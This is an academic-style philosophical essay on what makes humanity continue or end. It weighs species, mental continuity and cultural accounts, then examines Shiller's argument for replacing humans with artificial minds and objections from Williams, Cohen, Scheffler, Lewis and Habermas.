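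The theories disagree about whether an AI could be one of us. If animalism is true, no non-biological AI can be one of us, however wise or kind it is, and if only such AIs remained, we would be extinct. If we are minds, the answer depends on what a mind requires. If consciousness requires living tissue, an ordinary computer is still ruled out, though for a different reason. But functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. If they are right, an AI with the right kind of consciousness and the right mental continuity might count as one of us, and we might still exist in a world that contained only such AIs. Sauchelli doubts that digital systems can have the necessary kind of consciousness.

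Sauchelli's best case for choosing between the theories is gradual replacement. The environment deteriorates so badly that people can survive only by replacing their bodies with non-biological material, until only the upper brain or the nervous system is left of the original. They may later return to biological bodies. An animalist has to call the replacement extinction, even one who has widened the species to H. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree, and he advises them to adopt a psychological theory. If we are minds held together by memory, an event that interrupted everybody's memories could also be an existential risk, even if it left their bodies healthy.

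A theory of this kind can help us judge whether a person would survive being uploaded, but it is much less useful when applied to her great-grandchildren, who won't remember her life anyway. Continuity between generations has to be cultural, and children acquire it by learning a language, hearing stories and finding out what earlier people did. Walker suggests that AI systems would be our descendants in this cultural sense, even if they are made of silicon. Cultural continuity is therefore easier for a machine to achieve than continuity with a person's mind. It seems too little on its own, because libraries preserve a great deal of culture, yet few people would say that humanity had survived if only its libraries remained.

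### A mixture

Each account leaves something out, so one could combine them. Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity is "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", and that all the parts are necessary. Humanity therefore ends in Last Man Standing, because two people are unlikely to flourish or to advance science and culture. It also ends in the Stupid Virus, where people lack reason, and in Hell on Earth, where they don't flourish. It ends too if uploads or AI systems replace us, even if they can do everything we do. On her view, intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction.

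She accepts that she has to explain why bodies matter, and she borrows an idea from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Which species does the thinking may have no cosmic importance, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. Sauchelli objects that this kinship could justify choosing one policy over another only if there were a sufficiently strong reason why it should matter. The demand is fair, because people have also felt kinship with their own race, and that feeling didn't justify anything.

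Flourishing is a more doubtful part of what humanity is than bodies are. If it is a part, humanity cannot be suffering in Hell on Earth, because humanity no longer exists there. Finneron-Burns recognizes the alternative that humanity continues in such a world but loses its value. This suits constitutive risk better. A world of miserable people may be an existential catastrophe, but if they are miserable in the way we would be in their place, what they are has not changed.

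### Has human nature changed?

In 2009, the philosopher Norman Daniels asked the more modest question of when a change in people would amount to a change in human nature. He took human nature to be a set of universal features, each of which varies widely. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, draws three conditions from his analysis.

The trait has to be important to us. If scientists altered pigs so that their organs produced human proteins, they would have changed pig biology a good deal, but hardly anyone would think they had changed the nature of pigs, whereas everyone would think so if the pigs could talk. The change also has to be large. Making people slightly more empathetic would not be enough, but enabling them to read minds would. Finally, the change has to affect most of the population. Making a few people very shy would transform their lives without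 changing human nature, but making most people very shy could change it.

The third condition is why Daniels thought genetics was unlikely to change human nature. *The ethics of impossible and possible changes to human nature* (2012) summarises his view that genetic interventions work on one individual at a time, while human nature describes people as a whole. His conditions suit constitutive risk well because it also concerns populations, but someone still has to decide which traits are important.

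Lewens would rather drop the concept of human nature. He argues that it conflates traits that mattered in our evolution, traits that nearly everyone has and traits that are "hardwired". Imitation seems an excellent candidate for human nature, since it is found in every society and may explain much of our success with tools, but the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that babies learn to imitate, partly by watching their own hands and looking in mirrors. If learned traits can belong to human nature when they are widespread enough, it is hard to exclude eating with chopsticks or recognising David Beckham, as Lewens told Richard Marshall in an interview. Lewens thinks only a notion this permissive is respectable. Under it, human nature has changed often in our history, and the notion offers no guidance on whether to change it again.

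Lewens also thinks the concept does harm, because people who believe in hidden essences tend to believe in racial ones. It also cannot separate healing from enhancement. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes enhancement but allows parents to heal a sick child, because he thinks healing lets her natural capacities flourish. Lewens responds with the example of phenylketonuria (PKU), an inherited disease that causes severe learning difficulties unless the child eats a special diet from birth. If the abilities she develops on this highly artificial diet are natural, it is hard to say why the abilities she could gain from genome editing are not.

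Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, accept part of this. They start from the philosopher Allen Buchanan's definition of human nature as the traits that most mature humans have, that education cannot easily remove, and that help to explain widespread behaviour and our differences from other animals. Such traits can be good or bad. They may include a bias against strangers, which nobody has a reason to keep just because it is natural. But to apply this definition, Groll and Lott argue, one already needs an idea of how a creature of that kind develops when things go well, because "mature" can't mean "as most individuals turn out". Only a few mayflies out of thousands ever reach adulthood. Birds around Chernobyl have unusually small brains, and if the same radiation covered the whole earth, it would still be right to call the birds stunted.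 Groll and Lott call the human version of this idea "human form", and argue that whatever belongs to it is part of what is good for us.

They don't say what human form contains, so their argument doesn't settle any particular case. It also works better for individuals who fall short of their kind than for a kind that has changed. If small-brained birds bred true for ten thousand generations and did fairly well in a new niche, it would eventually become odd to keep calling them stunted.

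Lewens is right that "this would change human nature" is not an objection by itself. But one can state a constitutive risk without that phrase by naming a trait, such as responsibility or the capacity for grief, and saying that most people would lose it or have it in a very different form. Daniels's conditions still make sense when read this way.

### Three changes

In one hypothetical case, geneticists remove from the whole population a variant that causes phenylketonuria (PKU). In a second, they make most people so much less shy that somebody of average shyness today would be among the shyest 5%. In a third, uploads replace all biological people, and each upload keeps the memories, skills and values of the person it came from.

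| Account | PKU variant removed | Most people far less shy | Uploads replace everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Species | Still human | Still human | Not human |
| Capacities | Still human | Still human | Human if they really have the capacities |
| Continuity of minds | Still human | Still human | Human if a mind can run on a computer |
| Finneron-Burns's mixture | Still human | Still human | Not human |
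| Fukuyama's Factor X | Still human | Probably still human | Not human |
| Daniels's conditions | Human nature unchanged | Human nature changed | Human nature changed |

All the accounts agree about PKU. The edited children have human parents, lose no capacity and can learn without a special diet. Daniels's conditions give the least obvious result, because the ability to learn is important and the effect on a child with the disease is large. But most people never had the disease, so removing the variant from everyone changes the lives of only a few. Lewens would reach the same practical conclusion without asking about human nature, since the disease is bad for those who have it.

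Other diseases are harder cases, at least for Fukuyama. Reason magazine raises the example of a gene for suicidal depression, and quotes his view that "if we never felt jealousy, we would also never feel love". If good and bad emotions depend on each other, removing a disease of the emotions might also remove something he counts as part of Factor X.

Making most people much less shy would meet all three of Daniels's conditions, because the change would be large, reach most of the population and affect how people deal with one another. It would meet almost no one else's. Less shy people would still belong to the species, and they could still reason, form friendships and read old novels, though they might not understand some of the love scenes. Goldin objects to abolishing unpleasant emotions, not to reducing one of them. Fukuyama might share some of Daniels's concern, since in the interview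 he worries that societies would breed for compliance and people would lose their willingness to take risks, which is also a matter of degree.

The accounts in the table disagree less than they appear to. Most are tests of whether our successors have stopped being human, while Daniels's is a test of whether something important about humans has changed, which can happen even if they remain human. Constitutive risk covers traits that successors hold "in altered form", so it includes the shyness case even though the people in it are as human as we are.

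Uploads raise two separate disputes. The first is whether they would be conscious. If not, they fail any capacities test that includes feeling, and psychological theories that require consciousness exclude them too. Fukuyama says he has no idea how anyone would find out whether a machine had feelings. The second dispute is about bodies, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that uploads were conscious. Finneron-Burns would still say that humanity had ended, while a functionalist who thinks we are minds would say that everyone had just moved from a body to a computer. Better science might settle the first dispute, but it is hard to see what evidence could settle the second.

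### If no single step crosses a line

Most of these changes would probably happen gradually. Suppose each generation differs so little from its parents that nobody could sensibly call the parents human and the children not. Since we are human, our children would be human, and so would their children. Repeated over enough generations, this reasoning seems to prove that our descendants will be human whatever they become, even a hive mind. This is a version of the ancient puzzle of the heap. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, it seems that a heap would remain even after every grain was removed. Finneron-Burns meets the same puzzle when she asks how many survivors it would take to make up humanity.

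Something must be wrong with the reasoning, because it would also show that a tomato is a person. Humans and tomatoes have a common ancestor, and an unbroken series of parents and offspring connects each of them to it, with no dramatic step in either series. Kornienko uses tomatoes as her example of an obviously different species and Neanderthals as an unclear one, since they interbred with our ancestors and left some of their DNA in many people alive today. Biologists can disagree about Neanderthals and still be certain that tomatoes are a different species. Similarly, someone may be unable to say whether people who got a tenth of their ideas from a brain implant still thought for themselves, and yet be certain that the Borg do not.

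So the distinction survives, but gradual change makes it harder to use because there is never an obvious moment to stop. Laws often deal with this by choosing a slightly arbitrary point, as when many countries treat people as adults at 18, although people mature gradually. Fukuyama fears that a blurred boundary would have a worse effect. Following Nietzsche, he argues that if there are gradations between human and non-human, there must also be gradations among humans, and the strong will no longer feel bound to treat the weak as equals. This is a good reason to draw the legal line generously, but it doesn't show that there is a sharp line in nature.

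Goldin sees a harder problem, that the standard can change along with the people. His list of capabilities depends on what people value and have valued. As small neural implants add up and brains become more integrated with AI, people's idea of a human life may change too, until the members of a collective mind sincerely call themselves human. Goldin asks what could prevent this and replies, "I am afraid that I have no answer." He can only hope that political debate will hold back those who want to rush ahead.

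A partial answer is to compare every generation with the same starting point, because comparing each generation only with its parents would miss a slow constitutive change. Daniels requires a large change, and whether a change is large depends on what it is compared with. Suppose we could measure people's ability to disagree with those around them, and it fell by 1% in every generation. After *n* generations, the fraction remaining would be 0.99ⁿ. Compared with their parents, people would never have lost more than 1%, a small change. Compared with the first generation, they would have lost half after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years, and 87% after 200 generations.

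It is less clear which starting point to measure change from. Kornienko notes that average global life expectancy rose from 34.1 years in 1913 to 71.0 in 2021, and she thinks our ancestors would have regarded us as superhuman. In her view, people have changed human nature repeatedly and remained human throughout. Life expectancy isn't her best evidence, because much of the rise came from fewer children dying, but her point about information and communication is harder to dismiss. A forager from 10,000 years ago who took her own band as the standard might see a city of strangers staring at screens and conclude that something essential had been lost. If people today take themselves as the standard, they can measure how much their successors have changed, but they would still have to show that the change was a mistake.

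## Would it be a loss if changed successors lived well?

Suppose that in a few centuries our successors are happy, wise and numerous. They are kind to one another and understand the universe better than we do. They also lack something that makes us what we are, or have it in a very different form, but nobody suffered during the change. Anyone who thinks this would be a loss has to explain what is wrong with a world that satisfies everyone living in it. Some philosophers see nothing to regret, and at least one thinks we should help bring such a world about.

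The simplest reason not to regret having changed successors who lived well comes from Bostrom, who doubts that "the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value". *Whose Survival?* (Højme 2019) quotes and criticises this remark. Species boundaries mostly follow descent, and it would be a strange coincidence if the boundaries of value were the same. Someone who loves a friend's wit would presumably love it just as much if the friend turned out to have an extra pair of chromosomes.

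The remark removes one bad reason for regret, but it doesn't show that our successors would have the things we value. Højme asks which values future kinds of humanity could share with us, given that they may live in conditions nobody can now imagine. This uncertainty is a problem for optimists too, because it is hard to be sure that our successors will live well if we can't say what they will care about.

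### Shiller's argument for replacement

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes much further than Bostrom. His argument has five steps:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally. They could be conscious, fall in love and write novels about self-doubt.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out our faults, such as ageing, cruelty, bias and desires that nothing could satisfy. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors to survive, whether or not those traits made them happy.
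3. If we can make later generations far better off without giving up much ourselves, we ought to, even when different individuals will exist as a result. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and they would support much better lives if we spent them on artificial creatures instead of human beings.
5. So once such creatures are possible, we should arrange our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

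The replacement Shiller proposes would not involve force or suicide. Each generation could have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He claims that replacement would be the "good and decent" thing for us to do as a species, but not that it would be a duty.

He openly assumes the first two steps. He considers it very reasonable to doubt that anyone could create an artificial mind, or know that they had. But that doubt doesn't reveal a flaw in his moral reasoning, and people who rely on it would struggle to defend their position if science showed that both were possible.

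Most of the moral reasoning is in the third step, which Shiller derives from a principle that few people reject: we shouldn't make ourselves better off when future generations would lose far more than we gain. For example, it would be wrong to heat the planet for profit. But a different energy policy would lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people in the overheated world wouldn't have existed without the policy that overheated it. If their lives were still worth living, the policy wouldn't have made any of them worse off. Shiller infers that the policy is wrong because it chooses a future with less well-being over one with more. We would also be choosing less well-being over more if we declined to create a much better future. He concludes that anyone who accepts a duty not to worsen the future should also accept a reason to improve it.

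The inference is good but not conclusive. One could say instead that we owe whoever comes next a decent life, which the overheated world wouldn't provide. The energy policy would violate that duty, but the duty wouldn't require anyone to replace decent lives with superb ones.

Shiller also responds to the idea that imperfections make human lives better. He agrees that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. But he argues that it would be remarkable luck if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery, and that designers could give artificial creatures mortality, gambling problems or neurotic insecurity about love if these turned out to be good for them. To those who value humanity as part of the world's diversity, he replies that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we might keep a token number of humans in small communities. The second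 suggestion is unlikely to reassure people who want humanity to continue, because they usually hope for more than a token number of survivors.

### Replacing people with happier people

The third and fourth steps don't depend on the successors being artificial. Shiller himself compares his argument with the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one who can expect the best life. Suppose the people of one valley have a strong hereditary tendency to gloom, their neighbours are cheerful, and the same farmland could support either group. Shiller's reasoning implies that the gloomy people would do a good and decent thing if they had fewer children and left the land to their neighbours' descendants, a suggestion most people would find repellent.

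Shiller could reply that his principle covers only great improvements with minor downsides, and that the gap between gloomy and cheerful humans is small. He could add that the suggestion would humiliate living people, which is itself a downside. Both replies are fair, but the conclusion would still follow if the gap were wide enough and the suggestion were made tactfully enough.

The argument doesn't justify killing people to make room for happier ones, because existing people would lose everything. The argument's condition about such losses and Shiller's refusal to justify force protect them, but nothing in his account of what makes a future good would count against the exchange. The artificial successors would have the same reason to make way once somebody designed creatures whose lives were much better than theirs, and this would go on until no large improvement was possible.

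### Which side are you on?

Shiller ends his article by asking us to "have the grace to step out of the way". Bernard Williams imagined a very similar proposal in *The Human Prejudice* (2008) and thought it showed what was wrong with the outlook behind it. In his scenario, benevolent and reasonable aliens arrive on Earth. They have learned from long experience that attachment to one's own species makes societies unstable, so they offer to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans resist, while others collaborate on principle. The aliens might then conclude that things would never improve in this part of the universe until humans were gone. Williams thinks collaborators who balked at this couldn't be sure their reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice. He says the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

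Williams starts from the claim that there is no cosmic point of view. Human beings are neither important nor unimportant to the universe, but they are important to us. Critics of this preference for human beings, such as the philosopher Peter Singer, reply that we should instead value self-awareness, rationality and similar properties, whatever species has them. Williams asks why those properties should count when being human does not. If they count because we prize them, then being human should count too, since we also prize human beings. If they count because a world containing them is simply better, the critics have brought back the cosmic point of view.

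The same question applies to Shiller's claim that artificial lives would be better. Human beings developed the standards by which those lives would be better, and most people who hold those standards also want there to be human beings. According to Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016), Savulescu answers that we have a reason to relieve pain because pain is bad, whatever we happen to prize. Grau defends Williams by pointing out that if such reasons exist, one of them might be a reason to care about humanity. This puts the preference for better lives and the preference for there to be human beings on an equal footing, but it doesn't tell us what to do when they conflict, as they do in Shiller's case.

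Williams also attacks the idea of an impartial observer who takes in all the suffering in the world equally. He thinks being such an observer would be an unendurable nightmare, and that people who took one as their guide would annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu both object that he leaves out happiness. Grau replies that the pleasures would be little consolation to anyone who felt all that pain. But a doctor deciding which of two patients to treat first needs to know how badly each is suffering, and doesn't need to feel it. Shiller can likewise compare two populations without feeling what their members feel.

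### Does loyalty differ from prejudice?

Williams knew that people would compare loyalty to one's species with racism, but he thought the two were different. Racists seldom treated "he's black" as a reason in itself, and when they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about intelligence or morals. But "it's a human being" does seem to be a reason in itself. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are like.

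Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu are not convinced. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, they argue that a racist could also treat whiteness as a basic reason, and that it is an accident of history that most racists looked for further reasons. Humans have never had to justify their preference for humans, perhaps because no other creature could ask them to. They also change the example so that the humans in the building are permanently unconscious. They expect that people would be much less eager to rescue them, which suggests that we are moved by the thought of persons with minds. Grau replies that our practices also show a concern for humanity as such. For instance, we don't eat our dead, although corpses have no minds.

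Pugh and his co-authors think there is a better defence of partiality to humans, adapted from the philosopher Thomas Hurka's account of partiality to compatriots. On this account, partiality is reasonable between people who share a history that produced something good. Two former SS soldiers have no such reason to favour each other, because the history they share was evil. A man has no special reason to favour an exact replica of his wife, because he has shared nothing with the replica. But humans share a history in which they developed language, science and art. The three philosophers would therefore allow a rescuer to save a human before an equally valuable alien. Up to a point, they would also allow us to save humanity over a more valuable alien civilisation.

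They add that refusing to create a being doesn't harm it, so preferring human successors would wrong nobody who failed to exist. This defence is incomplete, since wanting all future people to be white would also harm nobody who failed to exist, yet it would still be vile because of the contempt it expresses for people alive today. A preference for human successors expresses no such contempt so long as there are no artificial persons to despise. If some already existed and learned that we were keeping their numbers down out of loyalty to our own kind, they would have a complaint that a racial minority would recognise. Loyalty to humanity does therefore differ from racism, but part of the difference depends on whether artificial persons already exist.

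It is also unclear whom Williams's loyalty covers. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the people we know are made of silicon. He thinks we would hardly mind, and takes this to show that species doesn't matter. Grau thinks it shows only that the biologist's concept of species doesn't matter. He thinks our silicon neighbours would count as human in the ordinary sense, which is much older than genetics. If so, artificial successors who grew up in our families and shared our way of life might count too. The loyalty that gives us a reason to resist alien managers may then give us no reason to resist successors we had come to regard as our children.

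### Keeping what already exists

The left-wing philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a reason for regret that doesn't depend on taking sides. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping existing valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. He thinks we can value a thing as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us.

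Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the first kind of valuing with Michelangelo's *David*. They suppose he carved it from a unique material and later saw that he could destroy it to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David*. Their example of the second kind is a bride who keeps her wedding dress although she could get a finer one. Cohen thought both kinds of valuing apply to human beings. He wouldn't have wanted geneticists to eliminate all our bad features, including envy, partly because those features are part of what makes us the particular creatures we cherish.

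Shiller asks what in us could be irreplaceable. He considers our naturalness, meaning that undirected natural forces produced us, but dismisses it as an arbitrary thing to prize. Cohen answers that a valuable thing needn't have any special quality to be irreplaceable. A world that exchanged *David* for *Eve* would contain more beauty but would still have lost *David*.

But humanity differs from a statue in that everyone now alive will die and new people will take their place whatever we decide. Pugh and colleagues point out that particular humans exist, not an abstract "humanity". Cohen's bias counts against replacing our species only if humanity is itself something that lasts, as a college outlasts its members. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes this idea as one of several reasons philosophers have given for thinking extinction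 especially bad. It isn't far-fetched, since people who mourn a dying language or forest think in much the same way.

It is also unclear whether something's mere existence gives us reason to preserve it. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo has only just finished *Eve* when he sees how to reuse the material for something better. Destroying *Eve* seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*, and they conclude that a shared history accounts for most of the reason to preserve something. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that someone who judges acts by their results can accept many of Cohen's verdicts by counting historical significance as a value. The loss would then be real, but a large enough gain could outweigh it. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason for preservation on psychological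 attachment and the pain of severing it. If that were the only reason, there might be little to regret in a replacement so gradual that nobody felt the pain.

Cohen's view permits improvements. He said that justice always overrides the bias, and that a large enough gain may do so as well, though we should lament what we give up. He also distinguished changing a thing from replacing it. He wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity without staying exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues think All Souls could install electricity but shouldn't turn its chapel into a gym. They think a similar distinction would allow drugs that extend life, and a drug that an envious husband takes to save his marriage, because these conserve something valuable. They call such changes "organic" and admit that the idea is hard to define.

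Whether a conservative accepts a change can depend on what counts as a replacement. Suppose humanity as it stands is worth 100 points and the bias in its favour is worth another 20. A Cohen-style conservative would reject a replacement worth 110 and accept one worth 200, with regret. If the same gain came in ten steps of 10 points each, and every step counted as a replacement, the conservative would reject the first step, and any later ones that came up, and so miss a gain that would have been acceptable all at once.

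That is backwards for anyone who thinks gradual change is safer. The conservative can avoid it by saying that small steps alter humanity without replacing it, but then the bias may never apply, however large the total change. Cohen imagined a man who replaces his defective flesh, bit by bit, with perfect artificial parts, and called this "ghastly". To explain why, he would have had to say what it takes for a human being to remain what he is.

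### What we need from those who come after

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks how much we depend on later generations. He describes a case in which you will live out a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler expects that many of your activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would then seem pointless. *Death and the Afterlife*, Boston Review's review of his book of the same name, quotes his conclusion that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. The prospect of humanity's imminent disappearance would threaten "our continued ability to lead value-laden lives" more than the prospect of our own deaths does.

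If Scheffler is right, Shiller may have underestimated how much we would lose by being replaced. His principle applies only when we would lose comparatively little, and a last generation that could no longer see the point of its work would lose a great deal. Shiller thinks the company of artificial offspring would prevent such despair, but that would depend on what people were working on. A mathematician might be delighted to hand her problem to somebody cleverer, while a comic novelist needs readers who can be embarrassed. So Scheffler's argument gives us a reason to want successors who can take up our projects, which may or may not require them to be human.

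The argument also concerns only people who live before or during the change. The philosopher Toby Handfield accepts that limit and argues that the most important reasons for prolonging our species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between these two kinds of reasons.

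Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. This would be a reason for humanity to survive that depends neither on our projects nor on the number of happy lives. As *‘Humanity’* explains, he thinks people can cherish something without wanting more of it. Someone who loves the Great Sphinx of Giza needn't want a second one. So Frick can hold that humanity should last a long time without holding that there should be as many people as possible. Finneron-Burns objects that humanity is more like a forest than the Sphinx, because a forest dies out unless someone keeps planting trees. Frick's view seems able to accommodate this, because replacing dead trees doesn't require planting as many trees as possible.

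Frick's account gives only limited support to the case against replacement. He thinks humanity is special partly because of complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art and a sense of history, and the wise successors could have all of these. His example of generations that each start from scratch adds a further condition, which is belonging to a continuing story. Those people have all their abilities but don't meet it. But an artificial civilisation might know human history better than any human historian and feel grateful for it. So the example gives us little reason to object to successors who are different from us, unless they have also forgotten us.

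### Goods that are good for us

Nicholas Agar objects to the difference itself. As Blackford (2021) explains in *Destiny and Desire*, Agar separates moderate enhancement, which improves people to levels within or near what is now possible for humans, from radical enhancement, which goes far beyond them. He accepts the moderate kind but rejects the radical kind, which would produce people much cleverer than Einstein or much longer-lived than Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. One of his reasons is a kind of species-relativism, the view that members of one species can be right to value an experience or way of life that has no value for members of another. For example, we are right to enjoy chess even though a creature that saw the outcome of every game at a glance would be right to find it dull.

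If Agar is correct, Shiller can't simply rank artificial lives above human ones, because there may be no common scale. But without one, nobody can rank them below human lives either. Agar can explain why we have no reason to want to become such creatures, but not why a world full of them would be worse. Relativism is also more plausible for chess than for pain. Most of the faults Shiller wants to leave out, such as cruelty and disease, would be bad for almost any creature.

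The philosopher Niko Kolodny put a related challenge to Scheffler, who thinks we should embrace our mortality. Kolodny asks why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human" if the alternative is a life that is eternal but no longer human. Blackford suggests it may be part of our nature to want to change our nature. He also thinks we have little choice but to judge the matter by our present values, which already include some willingness to see those values change. He therefore prefers small steps. His advice seems sensible for anyone deciding what to do next, but successors looking back with their own values might reach the opposite verdict and be equally justified.

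### When only one thing disappears

A less drastic change makes the disagreements easier to see. Suppose our descendants keep friendship, grief, humour, science and a sense of responsibility, but music means nothing to them. Perhaps their ancestors selected embryos for a calmer temperament, and indifference to music was a side effect. They are slightly happier than we are. They know that people once loved music, but they find this puzzling.

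These descendants would satisfy Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Williams would also have little to object to, since the descendants are plainly still on our side. Bostrom could call the change a loss, but one far too small to be an existential catastrophe. On Agar's view, music was good for us but isn't good for them, so nobody after the change is missing anything. Scheffler's argument applies mainly to living musicians, who would be writing for audiences that were going to disappear. Frick would have to say that humanity had survived but had lost one of its glories and damaged its sense of history, because people would read that Brahms mattered and not understand why.

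If well-being is just happiness, Shiller has no reason to regret the loss of music once the last music lovers have died. But he would have to say the same if humour and then friendship disappeared, provided that people became slightly happier each time. Eventually he would be approving of contented successors who had almost nothing in common with us. His own list of morally relevant traits includes personal relationships and artistic insight, so he may think that these are part of a good life in themselves. He could then regret the loss of music, but he would also have to accept that a world of happier successors could be worse than ours, and that we would need to know a great deal about them before stepping aside.

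Cohen's view most directly supports calling the end of music a loss, even if the change was worth making. The difficulty is that he would say something similar about the end of envy. Most people would miss music far more, and the obvious explanation is that music is good and envy is not. That explanation doesn't rely on the conservative bias, and Bostrom could fully accept it.

The bias would still affect how people felt about a trade. Suppose the same genetic change had also ended severe depression. Cohen was an egalitarian who wanted to remove the effects of sheer bad luck on how people's lives go, and he thought justice comes before conservation. He would probably have given up the music, and he would have thought it right to mourn its loss.

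## Can one generation wrong the next by designing it?

The descendants who feel nothing for music lost that capacity as a side effect of their ancestors' preference for calm children. Suppose instead that the ancestors had chosen this outcome deliberately, because they thought music a waste of time. The resulting world would be the same, but many people would think the second case worse, because one group had decided what another could love. This complaint is about the relation between the makers and the people they make, and it could hold even if the change were an improvement.

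### Lewis on power over later generations

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, made a complaint of this kind in *The Abolition of Man*, three lectures published in 1943. People spoke of man's conquest of nature, and Lewis asked who gained power from it, and over whom. His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. A passenger who pays for a flight hasn't become stronger, since the aircraft's owners can refuse to carry him, and aircraft can also be used to bomb him. The wireless can be used to spread propaganda. Contraception gives the living power over whether later people exist and, if they use it for selective breeding, over what those people are like. Lewis concluded that in every case some people use nature as an instrument of power over others.

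Lewis also argued that each generation shapes its successors and resists what its predecessors wanted. If one age learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, everyone born later would be weaker, however wonderful their machines, because the earlier age would have decided how they used them. Lewis imagined this happening in the thirtieth century, when a few hundred planners, whom he called the Conditioners, would rule billions of people not yet born. Jonas later made nearly the same point about genetic engineering.

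Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, but Lewis saw two differences between them and the Conditioners. First, the older educators had weak methods, while the Conditioners' methods would work. Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no turn for poetry, and Lewis credited the obstinacy of real mothers, nurses and children with defeating such plans. Second, the older educators were bound by the values they taught. Lewis used the Chinese word Tao for these values, a moral inheritance that he thought many civilisations shared. The Conditioners would stand outside that inheritance because they would be choosing which values to produce.

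It is then hard to see what they could base their choice on. If they can give people a sense of duty or take it away, Lewis argued, they can't appeal to duty when deciding whether to do so. They can't appeal to the good of posterity either, because they must also decide whether anyone will care about posterity. That leaves only their impulses, so Lewis expected them to rule by whim over people who might be quite happy but whom he would no longer call human.

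This last step is weak, because knowing how to remove a motive doesn't remove it. A mother who learns which hormones contribute to her love for her baby, and how to block them, still loves the baby, and that love gives her an excellent reason not to block them. The Conditioners could likewise keep acting on the values they already had. Lewis allowed that a moral tradition can develop from within, as a poet changes a language she loves.

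His argument about power doesn't depend on the claim about whims. Even planners with admirable values would be settling matters that later people would otherwise have settled for themselves. But the argument holds only if the planners' technique works almost perfectly and keeps working. If designed people can still change their minds, or bring up their own children differently, the planners' control may last only a generation.

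### Habermas on being the author of one's life

Lewis's planners had an all-powerful state behind them. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) worried about the more ordinary case of parents who buy traits for their children in a market while the state stays neutral. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), he argued that even loving parents could damage their child's understanding of herself by doing so.

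Suppose a girl learns at fifteen that her parents had a clinic edit her embryo to make her musical, and suppose for now that such an edit would work. Habermas thought that to take responsibility for her life, she has to be able to distinguish what she is from what other people have done to her. Other people shape every child's upbringing, but an unedited child also has a body that no other person planned, one that came from chance, or from God if she is a believer. Habermas drew on Hannah Arendt's idea that every birth is a new beginning. The edited girl learns that someone else's intention shaped her beginning. When she enjoys playing the cello, she may wonder whether the enjoyment is really hers, and she may no longer feel that she is the sole author of her life.

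She may also feel that she is not her parents' equal. Children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents, and a daughter may one day have to take away her father's car keys. But she can never change places with her designers in the same way, because she cannot design them. Habermas held that the morality of equal persons assumes that nobody's dependence on another person has to be permanent.

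The argument then moves from the girl to the species. People can live by a morality of free and equal persons only while they see themselves as free and equal. If design became normal, they might stop seeing themselves that way, and might stop caring whether they were moral at all. This is an unusual constitutive risk because people's understanding of what they are could change a great deal even if the edits themselves did very little.

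Habermas thought medical treatment was different. A doctor who corrects a gene for a terrible disease can assume that the patient would agree, and the patient may later confirm it. Parents who choose their child's genes in the hope of raising a cellist can't assume that the child would agree.

He argued only that nobody could rule out cases in which a child's own aims clashed with the design. He did not think that editing would violate the girl's rights, or that other people would necessarily treat her badly, and he admitted that people might get used to having been designed and respond with "so what?" Nobody can rule out clashes between children's aims and their parents' plans in ordinary families either, so the argument depends on whether a clash with a genetic design is worse.

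Several critics accuse Habermas of exaggerating what genes do. Wienmeister (2022), in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, replies that they mistake a question about how people understand themselves for one about cause and effect, though she admits that some of his wording encourages the mistake. Her reading fits his remark that the change would take place in the mind, however much or little the genes determined. But if, as this reading implies, the damage comes from what the girl knows, an edit that did nothing would harm her as much as one that worked, and her parents could protect her by keeping it secret. Anyone who thinks secrecy would make things worse has to say that the relation is wrong in itself, whatever the girl feels about it.

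### Is it any different from upbringing?

Parents already send children to tutors, music lessons and summer camps, and defenders of genetic choice ask why editing should be any worse. Habermas answers that upbringing, unlike editing, works through communication, so the child can respond to it. A girl whose parents make her practise can argue with them, and as an adult she can work out why they pushed her and free herself from their influence.

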